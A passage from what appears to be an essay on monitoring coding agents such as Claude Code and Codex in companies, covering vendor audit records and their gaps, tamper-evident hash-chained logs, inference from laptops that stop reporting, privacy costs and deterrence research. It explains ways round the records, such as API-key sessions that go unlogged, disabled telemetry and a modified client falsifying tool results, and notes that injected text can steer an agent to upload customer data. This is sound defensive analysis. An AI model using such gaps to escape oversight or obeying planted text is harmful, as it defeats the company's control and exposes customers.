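Anthropic's example hook writes to a file in the user's home folder. That is enough to track down a mistake, but a developer who made the edit on purpose can delete the entry. The hook needs to send its record to another machine to be of much use in catching deliberate edits.

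Another record covers some of what the hook misses. Since version 2.1.274, Claude Code's telemetry has included an event at the start of each session that lists the sources of the managed policy. Claude Code sends the event again if the policy changes or if Claude Code refuses to run because of the policy. An organization can add a hash of the complete policy to the event. Laptops with the same hash have the same policy, so an administrator can find any laptop whose policy differs from the rest. Anthropic leaves the hash off by default because someone could work out a short policy by hashing guesses until one matched.

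Changes that administrators make in the web console are easier to track because they happen on Anthropic's server. According to Anthropic, the audit log identifies the account and device used to make a change and refers to the old and new values.

### What the vendors' records leave out

Anthropic and OpenAI each offer a Compliance API, an interface that lets a company retrieve records of its employees' sessions. According to Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026), Anthropic's API began covering Claude Code sessions on users' machines on August 11, 2026. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a single transcript of prompts, responses and tool activity for each session.

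Anthropic makes this record as requests reach its servers and installs nothing on the laptop. The developer cannot remove her prompt from the record by altering Claude Code, because the model must receive the prompt to answer it. The record is therefore hard against her for requests she sends through the company's account.

Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* says that the transcripts cover the requests to Claude and its replies, "not what occurred on the device". They leave out any local file that the session never sent. They include the results of tool calls, but those results come from the program on the user's laptop, so a modified copy of that program could report that a command failed when it had succeeded.

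According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, the transcripts exclude Claude Code sessions that use a Console API key or a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock. They also exclude Claude Code's cloud sessions and any session under an agreement that Anthropic will not retain the data. Sessions that use a cloud provider also skip the policy download, so the least restricted sessions can leave the least evidence.

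OpenAI's *Governance* lists the contents of the Codex activity export as the prompts sent to Codex, its responses, token usage, and details such as the user, time and model. It doesn't list the commands that Codex ran on the laptop or the files it changed, and it doesn't mention excluded sessions. *Codex CLI Governance APIs* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent account, says that the export omits sessions that use an API key. Consistent with this, OpenAI forces Codex users on its employees' machines to sign in to its enterprise workspace, partly so that their activity appears in its compliance logs.

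An administrator can also interrupt the record by turning off the Compliance API for a Claude Console organization. Anthropic then stops recording the organization's activity, and nobody can recover the missing events. According to Anthropic, the activity feed still records who turned the API off and when, so an auditor can at least find the gap and ask about it.

Even a complete transcript does not show whether anyone properly approved the agent's access, as the software vendor Hyrax points out. However, a company can compare the transcript with its own list of approvals.

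### A hash chain with three entries

People who store a log may also be able to rewrite it. A hash chain makes this detectable by giving each entry a code, which is the hash of the previous code joined with the new entry:

$$c_i = \text{HASH}(c_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

A TPM uses the same calculation for its registers, and aiAuthZ's gateway links its audit records in a similar way.

For example, suppose each entry is the number of customer records that an agent read. Instead of using a real hash, we multiply the previous code by 31, add the new entry and keep the last three digits. The chain starts at 0.

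| Entry | Records read | Original code | Code if the second entry is 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4,800 | 172 | 420 |
| 3 | 3 | 335 | 23 |

If someone changes 4,800 to 48 but leaves the codes alone, an auditor who recalculates the second code gets 420 instead of 172 and knows something is wrong. A more careful forger would also replace the second and third codes, and then nothing in the log would reveal the change.

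The auditor can still catch this forger if the company has stored the latest code, 335, on a machine the forger cannot change. The altered log ends in 23, which doesn't match the stored code. The auditor can also use the stored code to detect a missing last entry, because the shortened log would end in 172.

Simple arithmetic is not good enough for a real log, because a forger could change 4,800 to 800 here and every code would stay the same. With a hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute.

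A stored code protects only the entries that came before it. If a laptop sends its latest code to the company once an hour, someone who takes over the laptop can rewrite up to an hour of entries.

Anthropic offers its customers a log that records access to their prompts and responses, but not what agents do. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes the log as signed and append-only, meaning that Anthropic can add entries but not change old ones. Customers can verify the log independently of the systems that deliver the records.

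### Keys that change after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey addressed the problem of a machine that an intruder might take over later in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). The laptop and a trusted server begin with the same secret key. The laptop uses it to compute a message code for the first entry, then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one:

$$k_{i+1} = \text{HASH}(k_i)$$

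Suppose an intruder takes over just after entry 500. He finds key 501 and can calculate every later key, but he can't run the hash backwards to get key 500 or any earlier key. If he changes entry 300, he can't compute a matching code. The server still has the first key, so it can work out key 300 and detect the change. Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt the entries with keys derived from the same sequence, so the intruder can't read old ones.

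The intruder can write anything from entry 501 onward, and his codes will be valid. He can also delete the last hundred entries and stop the laptop from reporting. Unless the server has a record of how many entries there were, this looks the same as a laptop that stopped working earlier.

The method is useful when planted text hijacks an agent mid-session. Entries written before the hijacking remain reliable, and they may include the one for the web page that contained the text, as long as the laptop wrote that entry before the agent acted on the page. The method protects much less against a developer who administers her own laptop, because she could copy the first key the day she receives the machine and later forge the whole log.

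Both methods protect only entries already in the log. If the agent's program never writes an entry for an upload, every code in the log will still be correct even though the upload is missing. The company therefore also has to notice when reports fail to arrive.

### What a silent laptop means

Claude Code numbers its events from zero each time the program starts. Anthropic provides the numbers for sorting, but they can also help detect lost events. If the collector has events 41 and 43 from one run but never receives 42, that event was probably lost. The numbers don't help if the last events of a run, or all of them, are missing.

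A collector may receive nothing from a laptop because the user has disabled telemetry or is on holiday, or because of a technical problem. Anthropic notes that if the script that supplies the collector's credentials fails, the collector receives nothing from that session until the script works again. Some versions of Claude Code also sent data in a form that Azure Monitor and certain other collectors rejected, so a routine update could have stopped data from many laptops being collected on the same day.

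An illustrative calculation shows how much a company can infer. Suppose it has 1,000 laptops and users have tampered with 10 of them. Eight of those 10 have fallen silent. Of the other 990, 5 percent are silent for innocent reasons, which is about 50 laptops. The share of silent laptops with tampering is then:

$$\frac{8}{8 + 0.05 \times 990} = \frac{8}{57.5} \approx 14\%$$

About one in seven of the silent laptops has been altered, compared with 1 percent of all laptops, so it makes sense to check the silent ones first. But most silent laptops have not been altered, so silence is a poor basis for accusing anyone. The company also misses the two altered laptops that keep sending reports.

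Server records can narrow the search. Anthropic says that telemetry and Compliance API records share user and organization identifiers, so a company can match them. Suppose 45 of the innocent developers didn't use Claude Code that week and the other five had a technical fault. Suppose also that six of the eight developers who tampered with their laptops kept using the company's Claude account.

| Silent laptops | Altered | Innocent | Share altered |
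|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | about 50 | 14% |
| With sessions in Anthropic's records | 6 | 5 | 55% |
| Without sessions in Anthropic's records | 2 | 45 | 4% |

The company now has 11 laptops to examine first, and more than half of them have a real problem. It should wait a little before comparing records, because new sessions take a few minutes to appear in Anthropic's records.

The comparison makes the other two altered laptops look less suspicious than before. Their users disabled telemetry and also switched to an API key or another company's model, so their records now look like those of someone on holiday. To find them, the company needs records that don't depend on the choice of agent, such as the database's own log. If the database sent 5,000 rows to a developer whose laptop reported no agent activity all day, someone should ask her why, although she may have run the query by hand.

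### Alerts that come too late

Claude Code supplies the raw events, but the company's own software has to detect a problem and raise an alert. Someone then has to read the alert and act on it. Uploading a customer export may take only a few seconds, and the company cannot make the recipient delete it. A log does not prevent this kind of harm, except perhaps by deterring employees who fear punishment.

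Monitoring is more useful when harm builds up slowly. The agents that Thakker described spent an average of nearly $14,000 an hour for a day and a half. If the rate was fairly steady, an alert in the first hour or two could have prevented most of the loss. A log also helps with damage that the company can repair, such as changes to files it has backed up. If an action cannot be undone, the company needs a control that blocks it.

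### The privacy cost of a fuller record

Investigators need detailed logs, but those logs can also record things unrelated to the investigation. A developer may paste a password into a prompt, ask for help with a letter about her health, or have the agent search a folder that also contains private files. Anthropic says that credentials and personal data are not masked in the transcripts, which it stores for six years by default.

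The log can also duplicate the data the policy is meant to protect. If the agent opens a customer export, some of the customers' details become part of the transcript. Anyone with a suitable access key can then read those details without querying the customer database. By default, the interface returns up to 10,000 bytes of each piece of text from a tool, and up to about a megabyte on request.

OpenAI tells companies to leave prompts out of telemetry unless their policy explicitly allows them to store the text. Anthropic recommends recording tool details only if the company has approved its collector for such sensitive content. Administrators who turn on prompt recording in Claude Code can collect more than they intended, because the program also records the model's responses unless they turn that off separately.

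A company can reduce the intrusion by collecting only basic telemetry from everyone and opening a transcript only when there is a specific reason. It can also ask Anthropic to keep transcripts for a shorter time, but it may then discover a leak after the relevant transcripts have been deleted, and extending the retention period later does not restore them.

A security monitor is harder to justify on a laptop that the developer owns. It would record programs and connections from her private life, and as the administrator she could turn it off. Server records are easier to justify because they cover only what she does through the company's accounts and services.

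## Workplace deterrence: whether the threat of sanctions changes behavior

Employees who expect that a log can lead to a warning or dismissal may follow a rule that no software enforces, an effect called deterrence. Deterrence is soft against the developer by definition, because she can still do everything she could do before. But if she administers her own laptop, deterrence may be the only control the company has over what she does with the files on it.

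### Weighing the benefit against the risk

In the simplest model, an employee compares what she would gain from breaking a rule with what she would expect to lose. The threat deters her if

$$p \times S > B$$

where $p$ is the chance of punishment, $S$ is how bad the punishment would be for her, and $B$ is the benefit of the violation. All three are her own estimates. If a company reads every log but its employees think nobody does, it can catch people but deters no one.

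Suppose a developer wants to use an unapproved agent because it would save her time. The time is worth 1 to her and the likely punishment would be a loss of 10, so she breaks even at a 10 percent chance of punishment. She uses the agent if she puts the chance at 5 percent, where her expected loss is 0.5, but not if she puts it at 20 percent, where her expected loss is 2.

Before a company can punish a developer for a violation, it has to notice the violation, establish that she was responsible and decide to act. *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) notes that studies of employees usually treat detection and enforcement together as the "certainty" of a sanction. Separating these steps is useful for coding agents because responsibility is unusually hard to establish. The agent works under the developer's account,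 so the records may look the same whether she ordered the action or the agent followed instructions planted in text it read.

Suppose the company detects 20 percent of violations and always punishes the people it can identify. If it can identify who was responsible in only 40 percent of the detected cases, the chance of punishment falls to 8 percent. The expected loss is then 0.8, and the threat no longer deters her. The weaker the attribution, the more violations the company has to detect to bring the chance of punishment back to 10 percent.

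| Detected cases in which the company can show who was responsible | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 10% | 100% |

If the company can attribute fewer than 10 percent of cases, even perfect detection isn't enough to deter employees. The company could threaten a harsher punishment, but an employer can do little worse than dismiss someone, and an employee who has already accepted another job may not much mind being dismissed.

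Punishing employees who follow the rule also weakens the threat, because it makes compliance less safe. If a compliant employee still has a chance $q$ of punishment, the condition becomes $(p - q) \times S > B$. With a 15 percent chance of punishment for breaking the rule and 6 percent for following it, a violation adds only 9 percentage points of risk, and the added expected loss of 0.9 is less than the benefit. A company would make this mistake if it disciplined everyone whose laptop stopped sending telemetry, since this usually happens for innocent reasons.

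### What employees told researchers

Researchers have mostly tested deterrence by surveying employees. D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies for *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse* (2009). They proposed that people who know about their company's security measures expect more certain and more severe punishment, which makes them less inclined to misuse its systems. The results supported this for security policies, training programs and computer monitoring. Expected severity mattered more than expected certainty, and the effect of both varied with people's moral standards.

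Trang and Brendel list this survey's correlations with misuse as −0.33 for expected severity and −0.26 for expected certainty. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is about 11 percent for severity and 7 percent for certainty. Most of the difference between employees who would misuse a system and those who wouldn't was therefore related to other factors.

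*Deterring Internal Information Systems Misuse*, a related survey by D'Arcy and Hovav, reports a different result on monitoring. The survey collected 579 responses in 2005 from employees of eight American organizations and from part-time business students, two groups that may overlap. People who were more aware of training programs, policies and preventive software said they were less likely to misuse systems, and training programs had the largest effect. Awareness of monitoring made no significant difference.

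Some of the disagreement may come from differences in analysis. The 2009 paper traced the effect of monitoring through the punishment people expected, while the earlier one compared all four measures directly with people's intentions. As another explanation, D'Arcy and Hovav noted that several people in their pilot study believed their employer recorded their email and browsing but doubted that anyone regularly looked at the records. In terms of the model, these employees thought $p$ was close to zero despite the monitoring. Many developers know how their company's logging works, so a log that nobody reads may deter them even less.

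### Averages across many studies

Trang and Brendel combined 35 studies published between 2003 and 2018, with 10,547 observations in total. They corrected the correlations for sampling error and for unreliable questionnaires. A positive correlation means employees who expected more punishment reported more compliance.

| What employees expected | Average correlation | Number of correlations |
|---|---|---|
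| Severe formal punishment | 0.289 | 28 |
| Certain formal punishment | 0.332 | 33 |
| Severe informal punishment, such as loss of respect | 0.227 | 4 |
| Certain informal punishment | 0.311 | 4 |
| Swift punishment | 0.219 | 4 |

Trang and Brendel call these average effects small to medium, but the effects vary a lot. For the severity of formal punishment, they estimate that the true correlation in most settings lies between 0.04 and 0.54. Sampling and measurement error explain only about a tenth of the differences between studies, so deterrence probably works much better in some workplaces than in others.

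One such difference is the kind of violation. Severity had an average correlation of 0.403 in studies of at least partly malicious behavior, such as unauthorized access, and 0.242 in the other studies. This fits the idea that people think about the consequences when they plan to do harm but not when they forget to lock a computer. But only one study involved plainly malicious behavior, and the correlation for certainty did not differ significantly between the two groups.

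Culture also seems to matter. The correlation for certainty was 0.560 in countries where people more readily accept unequal power and 0.291 elsewhere. The higher figure comes from only eight studies, but it is a reason for an international company not to assume that the same warning will work equally well in all its offices.

Trang and Brendel conclude that sanctions are justified as one tool among several. They expect sanctions to have less effect on daily routines and in Western countries. A developer's choice of coding agent is a daily routine, so their average may overstate the effect of sanctions on that choice.

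Researchers have also used many factors other than punishment to explain compliance. In *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2019), Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot drew on 95 empirical papers and classified 401 factors, because competing theories and inconsistent findings had made it hard to tell what drives employees' behavior.

### The excuses people give themselves

Siponen and Vance tested one of those other explanations in *Neutralization* (2010). Neutralization is criminology's term for the excuses that let people break a rule they otherwise accept. For example, an employee who denies responsibility tells herself that the violation wasn't really her doing. They examined such excuses alongside sanctions and found that the excuses were an important part of why employees break security rules.

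The simple model leaves this out, but guilt is easy to add as a further cost, $G$, which the employee pays whether or not anyone catches her:

$$p \times S + G > B$$

The developer with an 8 percent chance of punishment has an expected loss of 0.8. If breaking the rule would also cause her guilt worth 0.5, the total is 1.3 and she complies. If an excuse reduces the guilt to 0.1, the total is 0.9 and she breaks the rule, although the company's monitoring and punishments have not changed.

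Coding agents make it easier to deny responsibility. A developer who copies customer records herself knows what she has done, but if she gives an agent a vague task and it opens the records, she can tell herself that the agent chose to. A rule that says users are responsible for the files they let an agent reach would weaken that excuse, as long as people know the rule exists.

### What these surveys can show

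None of this research shows how many violations a threat of punishment prevents. Siponen and Vance described a situation to employees and asked how likely they were to do what the character did. This method lets researchers study misconduct without asking anyone to confess, but people may misjudge what they would do or give the answer that makes them look good.

Other studies ask respondents about their own workplace. Trang and Brendel compared the two approaches and found no significant difference in the results. This is only mildly reassuring, because the workplace studies also usually rely on self-reports, and some ask only what respondents expect to do. If employees understate their violations in both kinds of survey, the results could be wrong even though they agree.

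The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Fear of punishment may make people comply, but people who break a rule for years without consequences also learn that punishment is unlikely. Either would produce the correlations in these studies. An experiment that changed the threat for only some employees could help separate the two, but Trang and Brendel left experimental effects out of their averages.

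Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) argue that researchers should directly examine deterrence theory's basic assumptions, because these affect where the theory applies. Its main assumption is that a person weighs benefits and drawbacks before acting. That is plausible for a developer deciding whether to copy the customer database before she leaves for a competitor, but much less so for one approving her agent's thirtieth prompt of the afternoon.

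### When the approved tool is slow

The studies in Trang and Brendel's analysis all predate today's coding agents, so they provide no direct evidence about employees who use one without permission. The model is still a reason to look at what the employee gains, because using an unapproved agent, unlike many other violations, helps a developer do the work the company pays her for.

If the approved agent is slow, or the company hasn't approved one at all, the benefit of using an unapproved agent rises. Suppose it rises from 1 to 3. With a punishment of 10, the company needs a 30 percent chance of punishment to deter employees, up from 10 percent, which might require much more intrusive monitoring. If the company instead approves a good agent and the benefit falls to 0.3, a 3 percent chance is enough.

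A missing tool also gives the developer an excuse. She can tell herself that the company set a deadline and gave her no permitted way to meet it, and her manager may agree. If her colleagues use the same agent, she won't lose their respect either, so she faces little informal punishment.

A developer who breaks the policy also gets the benefit immediately, while any punishment may be months away. Some deterrence theorists argue that people discount a delayed punishment, which would weaken the threat, but others object that waiting for one can be unpleasant in itself. Trang and Brendel had only four correlations for the swiftness of punishment, too few to settle this.

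A company can find out whether its own tools are the problem by asking developers which agents they use and why. It will get honest answers only if it promises not to punish developers for what they say. If they cite a slow approval process, the company can fix that without watching anyone more closely.

### Who can be deterred

Deterrence works only on someone who knows the rule, expects the company to detect a violation and has something to lose. The determined user is the only one of the four parties who reliably meets all three conditions.

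| Party | Knows the rule | Thinks about detection | Has something to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless user | Perhaps, but doesn't have it in mind | Rarely | Yes |
| Determined user | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Agent | Only as text in its instructions | Not in a way a company can rely on | No job or pay |
| Outsider steering the agent | Perhaps | Perhaps | Little that the company can reach |

Even determined users differ in how easily the threat of sanctions deters them. An employee who wants to keep her job and knows that the database logs her queries has good reason not to query the customer table. One who has already resigned may have less to lose and may want the records more.

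A harsher penalty will not prevent a careless mistake, because a user who doesn't realize she is taking a risk doesn't weigh it. Punishment can still make her more attentive in general, and the training programs that did well in D'Arcy and Hovav's survey may work partly by reminding people that a rule exists.

A company can't dismiss an outsider. Criminal law may deter some attackers, but the authorities would have to identify them before prosecuting them. Someone who plants instructions in a public repository can use an anonymous account, and the company's records will show the name of the developer whose agent followed the instructions.

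Threatening the developer doesn't affect how the agent responds to instructions planted by an outsider. Suppose the planted text includes an instruction to upload a customer export. The model generates its next tool call from the text it has received, which doesn't include the developer's fear of dismissal. The company could add to the agent's prompt that the developer will lose her job if the agent leaks data. This might influence the model, but it would be one more rule in the prompt, and the outsider could write a competing one.

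Sanctions can still affect what the developer does beforehand, such as whether she turns off the sandbox, trusts an unfamiliar project or leaves a database password where the agent can read it. Punishing her for turning off the sandbox against the rules gives her a reason to leave it on. But if the company punishes her for any leak, however careful she was, being careful protects her less, which is the same problem as with the innocent employee. She may also hesitate to report a problem, even though an early report could let the company cancel a stolen credential before anyone uses it.

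### The case for soft controls

Soft controls prevent accidents better than punishment does, although they are weak against a determined user. A permission rule that keeps the agent out of the customer folder stops a developer's mistake just as she is about to make it, even if she has never read the policy.

Such a rule also makes any remaining violation more likely to be deliberate, as Saltzer and Schroeder noted of features that prevent mistakes. Without the rule, a developer whose agent opened the records can say that she didn't know they were there, and this may well be true. If the rule had been in place, she would have had to change a managed setting, start a different agent or move the files.

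Evidence of intent makes punishment more likely because the company has less reason to accept an innocent explanation. Suppose the company detects 20 percent of violations, with or without a soft control, and punishes only when it can show that the developer meant to break the rule. If it can show this in 40 percent of detected cases with only a written policy, the chance of punishment is 8 percent. If a soft control raises the 40 percent to 90, the chance becomes 18 percent, and the expected loss from a penalty of 10 rises from 0.8 to 1.8. This gives the developer a reason to leave the control in place, even though it is still easy to remove.

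It also takes away some of her excuses. She can't easily deny responsibility for something that required editing a settings file, and a message explaining why the program blocked an action reminds her of the rule just before she would break it.

D'Arcy and Hovav's survey offers some support for deterrence. People who were more aware of preventive software were less inclined to misuse systems, which the researchers interpret as a deterrent effect beyond whatever the software blocks. But they asked about access controls such as passwords and smart cards, some of which would have been hard to remove. A plugin that a developer can switch off with one command may deter less.

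The company can use this evidence only if it keeps a copy off her laptop and can rule out that the agent changed the settings without her. A sandbox that keeps the agent away from those settings therefore also helps show who changed them. It is only soft enforcement against the developer, but if it was running when the settings changed, it is much more likely that she changed them.

How far a company can rely on the threat of sanctions depends on how many violations it can tolerate. If it forbids unapproved agents mainly to control costs, deterring 95 of the 100 developers who would otherwise use one is enough. The same success rate would not protect the customer database, because five of every 100 people inclined to copy it would still do so.
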